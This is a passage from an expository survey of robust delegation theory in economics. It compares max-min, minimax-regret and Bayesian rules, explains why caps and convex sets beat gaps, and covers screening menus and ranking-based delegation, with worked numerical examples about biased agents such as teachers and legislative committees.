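A guarantee is robust if the payoff falls only slightly when the true distribution lies slightly outside the admitted set. Two distributions are close if a small shift in probabilities, or a small change in the values, turns one into the other. Every guarantee is robust in this sense if the principal admits all distributions with a given mean or variance, or all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move on average to turn one distribution into the other.

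Other common ways of describing what the principal knows can produce fragile guarantees. They include

- a range of possible values,
- a median or another quantile,
- the exact distribution of one component of a larger unknown,
- every distribution within a given relative entropy of a reference distribution, a distance that ignores how close the values are to each other, and
- a single prior.

A guarantee based on the mean is safer than one based on the median because a small change in the distribution can correct an error in the mean. If half of the buyers value the good at 0 and half at 99, the mean is 49.5. Moving a small amount of probability to a high value raises the mean to 50 and barely changes what any pricing rule earns, so a guarantee for all distributions with a mean of 50 nearly covers this one. Raising the median to 100, however, would require changing the values of half of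 the buyers.

Some rules are safe even with a fragile set. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that a guarantee is safe with any set if the principal's payoff changes continuously with the unknown fact. Caps in the running example meet this condition, although a range of biases is one of the fragile sets. If the principal allows for biases up to 1/4 and sets the cap at 0.75, its expected loss is at most 0.0417, and rises only to 0.0442 if the bias is 0.26. The guarantee is at risk under rules like the three-action sets discussed earlier, where a small change in the agent's preferences makes the agent choose a very different action.

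Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that almost any Bayesian rule is the max-min rule for some set of beliefs. In the running example, the cap of 0.711 is the max-min rule for the set of all distributions of biases under which it loses at most 0.0465 on average. This set includes the uniform distribution, against which no rule does better than this cap, so no rule can guarantee a smaller average loss. A principal could reach nearly any conclusion by choosing the set this way. Ball and Kattwinkel conclude that the reasons for choosing a set must come from outside the model, and that a simple or familiar result does not justify the set that produced it.

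### The dispute over worst-case design

Economists who use worst-case criteria often argue that the principal has no basis for a prior. Guo and Shmaya have in mind a firm that faces a kind of decision for the first time, or a university that hires in many departments whose job markets differ and change from year to year. Zhang and Zhou apply the worst case only to the facts for which the principal has no data.

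A Bayesian can reply that a rough prior is often good enough. In the running example, a principal that adopts the uniform prior for lack of a better one never has a regret above 0.0192, even if the prior is badly wrong, while the max-min cap can have a regret of 0.0417. But this reply depends on losses that change smoothly and stay moderate. It would be much weaker if one extreme agent could do irreparable damage.

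A second argument is that a rule may have to work in many settings. Hartline points out that computer scientists value an algorithm that many programs can reuse without redesigning it. A legislature that writes one rule for dozens of agencies is in a similar position. But a principal with dozens of agents may care more about the average result than the worst one, and it will gradually learn how biased they are.

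The oldest objection to max-min is its "extreme pessimism", in the words of the statistician Leonard Savage, who saw this as a reason to prefer regret (*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, 2021). When the principal knows only the range of possible types, max-min often gives a trivial answer. In *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (2025), for example, the worst distribution for a principal that maximizes its guaranteed payoff puts all the probability on the lowest type, while using regret gives an informative answer to the same problem. Guo and Shmaya (2019) add in *Robust Monopoly Regulation* that a group can more easily accept a policy with low regret, because no member will consider it a serious mistake.

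Defenders of worst-case design reply, as *Delegation without Priors* does, that a principal can want a guarantee without expecting the worst. This fairly answers the objection that the approach is too pessimistic, but the guarantee can still raise losses in other cases. In the running example, the max-min principal lowers its largest possible loss from 0.0957 to 0.0833 compared with the regret cap, but more than triples its loss with an unbiased agent. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often agents are unbiased, which the principal is assumed not to know. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives some weight to the best case and the rest to the worst. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) adapts it to an adviser who may be misaligned.

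Some economists also value worst-case design because it can explain why institutions use simple rules. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) accepts that worst-case design can justify a familiar format, and that it helps when the best rule depends too much on details the principal cannot know. But the paper finds no obvious way for it to help when the best rule is too complicated to run. Worst-case design also does not always produce a simple rule. In the running example, all three criteria lead to a cap, because the states are equally likely and the loss is a squared distance. In *Delegation without Priors*, where the principal guards against every distribution of states, the best rule combines a default action, a gap and an interval with random ends.

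## Why unknown trade-offs favour rules without gaps

In the running example, a cap beats every rule with a gap. That result depends on the agent's favourite action rising one for one with the state. If it rises by less, forbidding the middle of the range can help, but only if the principal can predict what the agent will do when it can't take its favourite action.

### When a gap helps

A teacher who gives nearly every student a middling grade has to separate good work from bad if the school forbids middling grades. Let the state θ be uniform on [0,1], as before, and let the agent's favourite action be 1/2 + (θ − 1/2)/4. The favourite ranges only from 3/8 to 5/8, while the principal wants the action to equal the state. Full discretion gives an expected loss of 3/64, or about 0.047, and a cap or floor inside that range would only make the agent respond less. If the principal instead allows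 just two actions, 1/4 and 3/4, an agent that minimises squared distance from its favourite action takes 1/4 in states below 1/2 and 3/4 in states above, and the expected loss falls to 1/48, or about 0.021.

When the principal knows the agent's preferences, ruling out gaps requires extra conditions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single interval is best when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) gives conditions under which the best set is two intervals separated by a gap.

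Now suppose the agent has the same favourite action in each state as before, but minds a unit of shortfall more than three times as much as a unit of excess. In state 0 its favourite is 3/8, and it would rather go up by 3/8 than down by 1/8, so it takes 3/4 there and in every other state. A more unusual agent, which minds shortfall more in low states and excess more in high ones, would take 3/4 when the state is low and 1/4 when it is high.

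| Allowed actions | Loss if the agent minds squared distance | Loss if it always takes the higher edge | Loss if it always takes the wrong edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.021 | 0.146 | 0.271 |
| Everything from 1/4 to 3/4 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Only 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The column headings describe how each agent behaves when its favourite action lies in the gap. Once the principal fills the gap, all three agents take their favourite action, so the differences between them no longer affect what they do.

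A Bayesian principal might still keep the gap. If most agents minimise squared distance and the rest always take the higher edge of the gap, the two-action rule has the lower average loss as long as the second group is less than about 21% of agents. The argument against gaps applies to a principal who cannot estimate that share.

### Which actions an agent might choose

Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, study a general version of this principal's problem. The principal knows the distribution of the state and the agent's favourite action in each state, but not how the agent ranks the other actions. Like Frankel's school, the principal judges a rule by its average payoff across states, assuming the agent has the preferences that make that average lowest. The action may have several dimensions, such as the drugs a doctor prescribes and the length of a patient's stay.

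Alonso and colleagues justify this split between what the principal knows and doesn't know with the example of an institution that outlasts its agents. A preference ranks every action in every state, and to estimate it the principal would have to watch agents make the same decision repeatedly under different restrictions. By the time the principal had learned one agent's trade-offs, another agent might have taken over.

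The main condition the agent's preferences must satisfy is strict quasi-concavity, which means that any action on the straight line between two others is better for the agent than the worse of the two. The agent therefore always gains by moving in a straight line towards its favourite action.

This condition determines which actions the agent might choose. If the straight line from an allowed action to the agent's favourite passes through another allowed action, the agent prefers the nearer one and will never choose the one behind it. If the line passes through no other allowed action, Alonso and colleagues call the action visible from the favourite. They prove that, apart from borderline cases, the visible actions are exactly those that some possible agent would choose. For any visible action, there could be an agent whose indifference curves are long, thin ellipses around its favourite,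 pointing at that action. This agent would accept a large move in that direction sooner than a small move in any other.

When actions lie on a line, at most two allowed actions are visible. If the agent's favourite action is allowed, the agent takes it. If it lies in a gap, the actions at both edges of the gap are visible. If it lies beyond all the allowed actions, only the nearest allowed action is visible.

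### Why filling in gaps is safe

A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. On a line, the convex sets are the intervals. Alonso and colleagues prove that adding just enough actions to any delegation set to make it convex never lowers the principal's worst-case payoff in any state. They assume that the principal's own preferences are quasi-concave, so that an average of several actions is never worse for the principal than the worst of them.

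Suppose first that the agent's favourite action is among those added, so the agent now takes it. This action is a weighted average of actions that were visible under the old rule. It therefore can't be worse for the principal than the worst of those actions, which some possible agent would have chosen.

If the favourite still lies outside the enlarged set, the agent takes an action visible in the enlarged set. Every such action is a weighted average of actions that were visible in the old set, so the same comparison applies. In both cases, the old rule's worst case was at least as bad as the new rule's.

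Some convex set is therefore always max-min optimal. Every optimal set is convex if the agent's possible favourite actions form a convex set with positive density throughout and the principal's preferences are strictly quasi-concave. Otherwise, a non-convex set can do equally well. For example, if an unbiased agent only ever wants 0 or 1, allowing just those two actions gives the same result as allowing the whole interval between them.

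In one dimension, agents with the same favourite behave identically under an interval, so the best interval is the same as in Holmström's theory. In the running example with a known bias, the best cap therefore stays the same, and the principal does no worse for not knowing the agent's trade-offs.

Alonso and colleagues also show that if an interval is optimal when the principal admits some collection of possible preferences, it stays optimal when the principal admits more of them, as long as all are strictly quasi-concave with the same favourites. Admitting more preferences leaves the interval's payoff unchanged and cannot raise the guarantee of any other set. But a principal that rules out some preferences by learning more about the agent may find that a gap has become worthwhile, as the teacher example shows.

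The principal will often know at least that a higher state makes the agent keener on higher actions. This rules out perverse agents like the one in the proof that takes the wrong edge in every state. Intervals remain max-min optimal with this knowledge, provided that the principal's preferences have the same property and are concave. The agent that always takes the higher edge is still possible, and it is enough to make the two-action rule worse than fixing the action at 1/2.

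McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, report that the convexity result also holds when the principal does not know the distribution of the state. Filling in a gap helps or does no harm in each state separately, so it does not matter which states are likely. The principal also lacks that distribution in *Delegation without Priors*, but the best rule there contains a gap. In that paper, the principal knows the agent's trade-offs and may randomize over delegation sets. With a bias of 1/2, the default action is 0.41 and the rule always forbids actions between 0.41 and 0.59. In state 0 the agent wants 0.5, so it is indifferent between 0.41 and 0.59. An agent that minded shortfall slightly more than excess would choose 0.59 over the default whenever the rule allowed it.

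### Limits that change the agent's direction

With several dimensions, a convex set no longer determines the agent's choice. Suppose a department divides money between staff and equipment, and its favourite budget exceeds a cap on the total. Every way of spending exactly the permitted total is visible from that favourite, so the department might cut both items a little or drop one altogether.

Two further results of Alonso and colleagues follow from this. The first concerns sets with fewer dimensions than the agent's favourites, such as a line in a plane. Nearly every favourite lies off the line, and the whole line is visible from there, so the agent might choose the worst point for the principal in every state. The principal would do better to fix the action. This result applies to a rule that sets the exact total of two actions, although such budgets work well under other assumptions, as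 a later section explains. In Frankel's model, for example, the school knows how a teacher with a constant bias trades one student's grade against another's.

The other result applies in two dimensions. If the favourites fill a region whose boundary has no straight stretches, and the principal's preferences are strictly concave, then the boundary of the best set has no straight stretches either. An agent whose favourite lies just outside a straight edge might choose any point along it, including the far ends. If the edge bulges outwards slightly, the agent prefers points on the nearer part of the bulge to the far ends.

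In the best-known example in this work, the state θ lies in a disk of radius 1, with all directions from the centre equally likely. The agent wants the action to equal θ, and the principal wants it to equal λθ, where λ is between 0 and 1. They agree on the direction of the action but not on its size. For instance, the action might change two budgets. Both sides agree on the proportions, but the agent wants larger changes.

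If the principal knows that the agent minds only the distance from its favourite, the best delegation set is a smaller disk with the same centre. An agent whose favourite lies outside it moves straight back to the edge, keeping its direction. The best radius r is λ times the average distance of the states beyond r, by the same reasoning that set the best cap. When every distance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, that average is (1 + r)/2 and

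r = λ/(2 − λ).

Alonso and colleagues give this radius for a uniform state. If the state is instead equally likely to fall anywhere in the disk's area, the radius is slightly larger, 0.366 rather than 0.333 at λ = 1/2.

Now suppose the principal doesn't know the agent's trade-offs. An agent whose favourite lies outside the permitted disk can see an arc of its edge, and might take any action on that arc. With a radius of 0.43 and a state at distance 1, the arc extends about 65 degrees to either side of the direction that both parties want. For a squared loss and a state at distance ρ, the worst action on the arc costs the principal

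λ²ρ² + (1 − 2λ)·min(r, ρ)².

The radius appears only in the second term. If λ is below 1/2, that term is positive and the principal should set the radius to zero. If λ is above 1/2, the term is negative and the principal should allow everything. At exactly 1/2, the radius makes no difference to the worst case.

The table assumes that every distance is equally likely. The second and third columns describe an agent that minds only distance.

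| λ | Best radius | Loss at that radius | Worst-case loss at that radius | Loss with no discretion | Loss with full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.094 | 0.120 | 0.053 |

Not knowing the agent's trade-offs therefore leads the principal to allow less discretion when λ is 0.4 and more when λ is 0.6. In the second case, the principal allows actions that it would not want in any state, since its ideal actions all lie within 0.6 of the centre. It accepts them because limiting the distance from the centre might cause worse errors in direction.

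The max-min rule changes abruptly at λ = 1/2, but the guarantees on either side are nearly equal. At λ = 0.49, the max-min rule gives the agent no discretion and loses 0.080, while a disk of radius 0.32 loses at most 0.082. But if the agent cares only about distance, the disk reduces the loss from 0.080 to 0.009. A principal would give up the disk only if it were very sure that it faced hostile trade-offs, or very averse to a slightly weaker guarantee. Further from 1/2, the choice of rule makes more difference to the guarantee. At λ = 0.6, full discretion lowers the worst-case loss from 0.094 to 0.053.

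### Agreement on many dimensions

Alonso and colleagues carry the same idea further with a state made up of many numbers between 0 and 1. The agent wants each action to match the corresponding number. The principal agrees on n₂ of the dimensions and may disagree on the other n₁. Its loss is the sum over all dimensions of the distance between action and ideal, raised to a power q. The probability density is at least γ at every state. Full discretion is then the only max-min rule if

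n₂/n₁ > (1 + q)·2^q/γ.

For a squared loss, the right-hand side is 12/γ. If all states are equally likely, the principal should impose no limits once there are more than 12 agreed dimensions for each disputed one. If the density may be as low as 1/2 in places, the threshold rises to 24.

A simple cap shows why agreement on some dimensions can make limits on others harmful. Suppose all states are equally likely and the principal caps the action on one disputed dimension, leaving the rest free. When the cap binds, every combination of the other actions is visible. In the worst case, the agent moves each agreed action as far as possible from the value both parties want, at an average squared loss of 7/12 per dimension. The cap can't reduce the loss on the disputed dimension by more than 1, so two agreed dimensions are enough to make the cap harmful in the worst case. The general condition is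 stricter because it must rule out every other delegation set too.

Alonso and colleagues call this a version of the ally principle, because an agent that shares enough of the principal's aims receives full discretion even where the two disagree. Their principal removes the limits because it fears how the agent would respond to them, whereas in Armstrong's model limits on a reliable agent matter less because the agent rarely wants to do harm.

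That fear is reasonable only if a limit on one matter can affect the agent's choices on others. A doctor who is forbidden to prescribe an expensive drug might keep patients in hospital longer, but would be unlikely to choose the wrong treatment for unrelated conditions. Zhang and Zhou study an agent whose payoff is a weighted sum of separate payoffs, one for each dimension. The principal knows those payoffs but not the weights. In this model, a cap on one dimension doesn't change the agent's behaviour on the others.

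Zhang and Zhou prove that a separate rule for each dimension is max-min optimal if the states are independent across dimensions. Their proof considers an agent that cares first about one dimension and uses the next only to break ties. The principal gains nothing by linking decisions against that agent, and separate rules perform equally well whatever weights the agent puts on the dimensions. When the principal knows the weights, it can often gain by linking decisions, for example by capping a weighted average of the actions. McGovern and colleagues also find separate rules optimal when the principal knows the agent's preferences but not how the states are distributed or related, again for payoffs that add up across dimensions and under a symmetry condition.

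Two principals who describe themselves as ignorant of the agent's trade-offs can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to limit a disputed dimension. A principal who knows that the agent's payoffs are separate across dimensions should limit the disputed one and leave the agreed ones unrestricted, while a principal who allows for any connection between dimensions may have to lift that limit.

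### When the favourite action is uncertain

All of these examples assume that the principal knows the agent's favourite action in every state, which in the running example means knowing the bias exactly. A principal might learn this by observing what agents chose when unconstrained, if it later found out what the states had been. The assumption would be a poor one for a new agent, or for one that behaved well while unconstrained in order to keep its freedom.

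Alonso and colleagues relax the assumption that the principal knows the agent's favourite action. The principal now knows only that the favourite lies in some set, which may vary with the state, so the agent might choose any action visible from any possible favourite. Filling in gaps is still safe by the same argument, so there is still a convex max-min rule.

When the bias is between 0 and B, this strengthens the case for the max-min cap of 1 − B. The agent with bias B is still the worst case, so the cap has the best guarantee among all delegation sets even if the principal also knows nothing about the agent's trade-offs.

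The extension is much more pessimistic when the principal does not know the direction of the bias. Suppose the agent's favourite action may lie anywhere within 1/4 of the state. Earlier, a principal facing a fixed bias of 1/4 or −1/4 could keep its loss to 0.042 by allowing actions from 0.25 to 0.75. But if the principal knows only a range for each state, it must also consider an agent that leans high in low states and low in high ones. These limits never constrain such an agent, so the loss is 0.0625, the same as under full discretion. No other delegation set has a better guarantee. A cap and a floor help here only if the principal knows that the bias is reasonably stable from one state to the next.

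The argument against gaps also assumes that the agent's information is fixed. In the published version of *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2024) study an agent that must first decide whether to learn the state. A gap can give the agent a reason to investigate by removing the compromise it would choose if uninformed. A principal can also use gaps to sort agents with different biases, as Tanner's menus do. Filling the gap would sacrifice either benefit, so a principal that relies on one has to weigh it against the risk that the agent will choose the wrong side of the gap.

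## Letting the agent choose among rules

Under a single cap, a slightly biased agent and a heavily biased one face the same limit, although the principal would like to limit them differently. Because the agent usually knows its own bias, the principal could offer several delegation sets, known as a screening menu, hoping that agents with different biases pick different sets. Tanner's example is American telecommunications, where the regional Bell companies could choose between price caps and plans for sharing their earnings.

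The agent must choose its set before it sees the state. If it already knew the state, it would pick whichever set contained the action nearest its favourite, and the menu would work like one large set of all the actions on offer. In Tanner's model, the agent learns its bias, picks a set from the menu, then sees the state and takes an action from that set. A legislative committee, for instance, has views on climate change long before it learns what a particular bill would do to emissions. When the agent picks a set, it can only compare how well each would serve it on average, and that comparison depends on its bias.

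### Why a menu of intervals fails

Suppose the bias is 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability, and losses are squared distances, as in the running example. If the principal knew the bias, it would set a cap of 0.9 for an agent with bias 0.1 and 0.6 for an agent with bias 0.4. But if it lets the agent choose between the two caps, the agent chooses 0.9 in both cases, because that cap allows every action the 0.6 cap allows and more.

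To separate the agents, the principal must offer two intervals, one with both a higher floor and a higher cap than the other. In Tanner's example, the choice is between the interval from 0.3 to 0.5 and the interval from 0.8 to 0.9. The agent with a bias of 0.1 picks the lower interval and the agent with a bias of 0.4 picks the higher one. The principal learns the bias, but its expected loss is 0.120, which is higher than the loss from fixing the action at 1/2 (0.083) or from setting the best common cap of 0.71 (0.047).

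In any menu of intervals that separates the agents, the more biased agent chooses the interval with the higher cap, while the principal wants it to have the lower one. A higher interval serves an agent worse in low states and better in high ones, and a more biased agent cares more about the high states, where it wants very high actions. So if the less biased agent prefers the higher of two intervals, the more biased agent does too.

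Tanner proves that some common cap always does at least as well as such a menu. Suppose the menu gives the less biased agent a cap of 0.5 and the more biased agent a cap of 0.9. Replacing both with 0.6 moves each agent's cap towards the one the principal would choose for it. If both caps are too low for both agents, the principal can raise them to the same level, and if both are too high, it can lower them to the same level. Floors don't change the conclusion, since an agent that leans upward never needs one. The argument works for any loss that rises ever more steeply with distance, including squared loss.

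### How a gap separates the agents

The principal can discourage the more biased agent from choosing the set with the higher cap by removing some of that set's middle actions. An agent with a bias of 0.4 never wants an action below 0.4, so a gap in the upper part of the scale hurts it. The less biased agent dislikes the gap too, but it also wants low actions in low states, so it will accept the gap if the other set on the menu leaves those actions out.

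A less ideological committee would thus choose the set with extreme options, and a more ideological one would choose the moderate set, a result Tanner calls counterintuitive. The less ideological committee may want to write a bill at either end of the scale, depending on the facts, while the more ideological one would use only one end.

Whether this helps the principal depends on how much the gap raises its expected loss. As before, a gap spreads out the agent's actions without changing their average. With a gap of width 2h, an agent with bias b chooses an action that is between b − h and b + h too high. If the principal's loss is the absolute distance between action and state, the spread doesn't change the expected loss as long as h is no larger than b, because the smaller errors exactly offset the larger ones. If the loss is the squared distance, the larger errors count for more, and the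 gap adds (2/3)h³ to the expected loss.

Now let the principal and both agents mind absolute distance, with biases of 0.1 and 0.4 as before. The best common cap is one minus the average bias, or 0.75. (Tanner illustrates this case with a common cap of 0.7, but his formula for the best cap gives 0.75.) Consider a menu of two sets:

- any action up to 0.4, or from 0.6 to 0.76
- any action from 0.4 to 0.745

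The agent with a bias of 0.4 expects a loss of 0.2148 from the first set and 0.2145 from the second, so it slightly prefers the second. The agent with a bias of 0.1 expects a loss of 0.068 from the first and 0.108 from the second, mainly because the second set lacks the actions below 0.4.

A second gap lets the principal move the two caps further apart. If the only values above 0.4 in the first set are 0.6 and 0.77, the principal can lower the cap on the other set to 0.744.

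| Rule, with absolute losses | Principal's loss if b = 0.1 | Principal's loss if b = 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cap of 0.75 | 0.1013 | 0.2513 | 0.1763 |
| Menu with one gap | 0.0998 | 0.2505 | 0.1752 |
| Menu with two gaps | 0.0985 | 0.2504 | 0.1744 |
| Best cap for each bias, if known | 0.0900 | 0.2400 | 0.1650 |

Both menus do slightly better than the common cap. The first recovers about a tenth of what the principal would gain by knowing the bias, and the second about a sixth.

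### When one cap for all is best

Tanner assumes that each party's loss is the distance between the chosen action and that party's ideal action, raised to a power q. If q is 2 (squared distance) or more, one common cap is optimal for any number of possible biases and any probabilities. If q is at least 1 but below 2, and every bias lies between 0 and 1/2, some menu with gaps does better than one common cap.

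The proof for q ≥ 2 takes any set with gaps, fills them in, and then lowers the cap until the agent is as well off as before. In one of Tanner's examples, an agent with a bias of 0.2 may choose any action from 0.2 to 0.3, or 1. Filling the gap and lowering the cap from 1 to about 0.746 leaves this agent equally well off but cuts the principal's loss from 0.063 to 0.030. The principal gains at least as much as the agent from filling the gap, and loses less than the agent from lowering the cap. More biased agents like the new set less than the old one, so they have no new reason to choose it. Repeating this for every set leaves a menu of intervals, which a common cap can match or beat.

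The boundary is at q = 2 because a narrow gap affects the two parties differently. Without a gap, the biased agent gets its favourite action and loses nothing, so a gap of width 2h causes it a loss proportional to h^(q+1). The principal is already at a distance b from its ideal, where small shifts up and down almost cancel, so its loss from the gap is proportional to h³. When q is below 2, the agent's loss shrinks more slowly than the principal's as the gap narrows, and a narrow enough gap deters the biased agent with almost no loss to the principal. This argument requires the less biased agent to have some bias, because an unbiased agent has the same ideal action as the principal and both would lose equally from a gap.

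With squared losses, both costs are (2/3)h³, and the principal must compare the cost of the gap with the value of the tighter cap it makes possible. Let the two biases be b₁ and b₂, with b₂ the larger, and let x be the distance of the best common cap from the top of the scale. Lowering the more biased agent's cap by a small amount ε costs that agent ε(b₂ + x)² and gains the principal ε(b₂² − x²). At the best common cap, the principal's gain from tightening the cap on one agent equals its loss from tightening it on the other, once each is weighted by its probability. For a small gap, it follows that

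Gain from the tighter cap / Cost of the gap = (x² − b₁²)/(b₂ + x)².

Since x is never larger than b₂, this ratio is at most 1/4. With biases of 0.1 and 0.4, it is 0.16. A principal with squared losses would therefore lose at least four times as much from a small gap as it would gain, however likely each bias is.

The benefit of a menu becomes very small well before q reaches 2. For the same two agents and q = 1.5, a gap lowers the expected loss only if it is narrower than about 0.08. The best single gap lowers it from 0.088 by about 0.000002, and a row of five such gaps lowers it by about 0.00001. A menu is optimal here by the theorem, but a principal would hardly notice the difference.

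### Agents that differ in what they know

Menus can do much more when agents differ in what they know about the coming state. Eugen Kováč and Daniel Krähmer study this problem in *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (2016), which Tanner calls the closest work to his own. They find that a menu can be optimal and that its sets may contain gaps.

A small change to the running example shows why knowledge is easier to screen for than bias. In this version, every agent has squared losses and a known bias of 0.2, but already knows when it picks its set whether the state will fall in the lower or the upper half of the scale. The best single cap is 0.8, which gives the principal an expected loss of 0.029. The principal can instead offer a choice between two sets, one with all actions up to 0.3 and the other with all actions from 0.7 to 0.8. An agent that expects a low state picks the first set, because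 its expected loss is 0.043 there and 0.083 in the second. An agent that expects a high state picks the second. The principal's expected loss falls to 0.019, the same as if the principal had known which half the state was in.

This menu uses only intervals, and it works with squared losses. An agent that expects a high state wants a higher set, and the principal wants that agent to have one. But when agents differ in their bias, the agent that wants the higher set is the one the principal trusts least with it.

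### Menus and commitment

A menu also requires the principal to keep its word after the agent has revealed its bias. In the example with two gaps, an agent that picks the moderate set reveals that its bias is 0.4, and the principal would then like to lower the cap from 0.744 to 0.6. If the agent expects this, it will pick the other set. A common cap avoids this problem because the agent reveals nothing before it acts.

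Gailmard (2008), in *Discretion Rather than Rules*, compares two ways a legislature can control a bureau that has private information. The legislature can write what he calls a "menu law", a schedule of policies and payments designed to draw out the bureau's information, or it can restrict the bureau to certain policies and let it choose among them. The best restriction is a single interval of policies. A legislature with every instrument available can do better than this interval, but if it cannot commit to honouring the schedule, the interval beats the best menu law it can write.

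Gailmard's menus include payments, which Tanner's do not. Tanner shows that payments can make a menu worthwhile even with squared losses, because the principal can charge the more biased agent for a higher cap. He also points out that a legislature can implement the best single rule by keeping a veto over the committee's proposals and fixing a default that applies if it uses the veto, but that this arrangement cannot reproduce a menu that separates committees by bias.

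### The common cap as a robust rule

With squared losses, Tanner's theorem supports a common cap under all three criteria for choosing a rule. It applies directly to a Bayesian principal because it holds for every distribution of upward biases.

A max-min principal who considers biases up to B sets a cap of 1 − B, which is also the best rule for an agent whose bias is known to be B. No menu of rules can do better against that agent, so offering a menu cannot raise the principal's guaranteed payoff.

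Offering a menu cannot lower the largest regret. The minimax-regret cap of 1 − 2B/3 is also the Bayesian cap when the bias is zero with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9, and it gives the same regret for both agents. A menu with a smaller largest regret would therefore have a lower average loss than the cap under those probabilities, which the theorem rules out.

A principal whose losses rise less steeply could gain from a menu, but only if it knew the possible biases quite precisely. Suppose it offers the menu with two gaps, and the larger bias turns out to be 0.42 instead of 0.4. The more biased agent then prefers the set meant for the less biased one, and the principal's average loss is 0.1802, compared with 0.1797 under a common cap of 0.75. The menu also relies on the agent moving to the nearer edge of a gap, and a principal that doesn't know the agent's trade-offs can't be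 sure it will.

The case for a plain cap still depends on knowing which states are likely. *Delegation without Priors* considers a principal that does not know the distribution of the state and knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias. A single rule designed for the largest possible bias again gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the bias varies with the state in an arbitrary way. No menu can improve on it, because no scheme gives a better guarantee when the agent is certain to have the largest bias. But this rule has the gap and random limits described earlier, so it is not a plain cap.

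## Rankings and quotas across many decisions

When the agent makes only one decision and its bias has no limit, the max-min principal gives it no discretion. An agent that wants the highest possible action takes the top of any delegation set in every state, so its choice carries no information and the principal does just as well by fixing the action.

A second decision changes this. Suppose a school requires a teacher with two students to give one of them a grade of 1/3 and the other a grade of 2/3. A teacher with bias b who gives grades a₁ and a₂ to students of quality θ₁ and θ₂ has a loss of

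(a₁ − θ₁ − b)² + (a₂ − θ₂ − b)².

When this is multiplied out, only the term −2(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂) depends on which student gets which grade. The bias multiplies only the sum of the grades and the sum of the qualities, and the teacher can change neither. A teacher with a bias of 0, 1/4 or 1,000 therefore gives the higher grade to the better student. Whatever the bias, the school's expected loss per student is 1/18, or 0.056, which gives a surplus share of 33%.

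Frankel calls a rule "aligned delegation" if it leads every possible agent to act as if they shared the principal's preferences. When there is just one decision, the only such rule gives the agent no say.

### Why a fixed list gives the best guarantee

In the general version, the principal writes a list of N actions for N decisions, possibly with repeats, and the agent decides which action goes to which decision. The agent may also use lotteries. For example, a teacher could give each of two students an even chance of an A or a B, as long as the expected numbers of A's and B's across the class match the list. The rule generally needs such lotteries when some decisions matter more than others.

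Frankel's main theorem assumes that the set of agents the principal thinks possible includes certain extreme agents, and that every agent in the set would assign the actions as the principal would under any fixed list. Under these conditions, the best fixed list is max-min optimal among all rules without payments, including rules under which the agent reports its preferences or chooses from a menu.

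For any rule, the proof constructs an agent against which the rule does no better than a fixed list. This agent has some ordinary preferences but also wants every action to be close to a remote target λ, with an added loss of (a − λ)²ⁿ for each action a. When λ is very large, the sum of the actions has by far the greatest effect on the agent's loss, followed by the sum of their squares, then the sum of their cubes, and so on. The agent therefore makes the total as high as the rule permits. Among the ways of reaching that total, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, and it continues in this way through the higher powers. Enough of these sums together determine the list of actions, so the agent uses the states only to decide which action goes where.

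In the limit, this agent uses the same list of actions whatever the states are. Suppose the principal replaces the original rule with that list and lets the agent assign the actions freely. The agent can still choose its old assignment, so it will change only to one it prefers. Since all agents assign a fixed list as the principal would, the principal does at least as well as under the original rule. The principal also gets the same result from every other possible agent, so the list's guarantee is at least as good as the original rule's.

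In the two-student class, giving the teacher more freedom can increase the school's loss. Suppose the school lets the teacher choose between two lists, grades of 1/4 and 1/2 for a weak pair of students and grades of 1/2 and 3/4 for a strong pair. With an unbiased teacher, the school's loss would fall from 0.056 to 0.031 per student. But a teacher with a very large upward bias always picks the higher list, and the loss rises to 0.073. The loss is the same with a very harsh teacher, who always picks the lower list.

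### Rankings when the agent sees every state first

If the agent sees all the states before acting, the theorem requires only weak agreement between the parties. Both must gain more, or lose less, from moving to a higher action when the state is higher, a condition economists call increasing differences. Under this condition, if a teacher has given the better student the lower of two grades, swapping the grades can only improve the outcome for both the teacher and the school.

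This covers teachers who have a constant bias, who want to give everyone a B, or who want to give only A's and F's. It also covers agents however they trade off shortfall against excess, so a fixed list avoids the difficulty that made gaps dangerous for a single decision. The agent only has to rank the decisions. Frankel's examples include a firm that pays $50,000 to the employee a supervisor ranks highest and $40,000 to the next.

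With a squared loss, the best action for the decision ranked jth from the bottom is the average value of the jth lowest state. For N independent states, each uniform on [0,1], that is j/(N + 1). The loss on that decision is the variance of the jth lowest state,

j(N + 1 − j)/[(N + 1)²(N + 2)].

The expected loss, averaged over all N decisions, is 1/[6(N + 1)]. With no delegation the loss is 1/12, so the surplus share is (N − 1)/(N + 1).

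With three students, the ranking's loss is 1/24. The best cap has the same loss when the agent's bias is known to be 1/4, but the principal can use the ranking without knowing the bias. The cap is better when the principal knows that the bias is small. For a known bias of 0.1, the ranking does better than the best cap only with at least 19 decisions.

A ranking also gives the principal less reason than a cap does to go back on the rule. If the states are independent draws from the same distribution, a school that receives an honest ranking has no better option than giving the jth lowest-ranked student j/(N + 1), which the rule already requires. Frankel notes that Chakraborty and Harbaugh earlier studied rankings as advice to a principal who does not commit to a rule.

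The guarantee depends on the agent treating all the decisions alike. A teacher who wants a particular student to do well can still misreport the ranking. Suppose there are two students, and the teacher has a bias of 1/4 towards one and none towards the other. The teacher then puts the favourite first unless the other student is better by at least 1/4, and the school's loss rises from 0.056 to 0.064. If the bias towards the favourite is 1/2, the loss is 0.083, and the school does no better than it would without the ranking.

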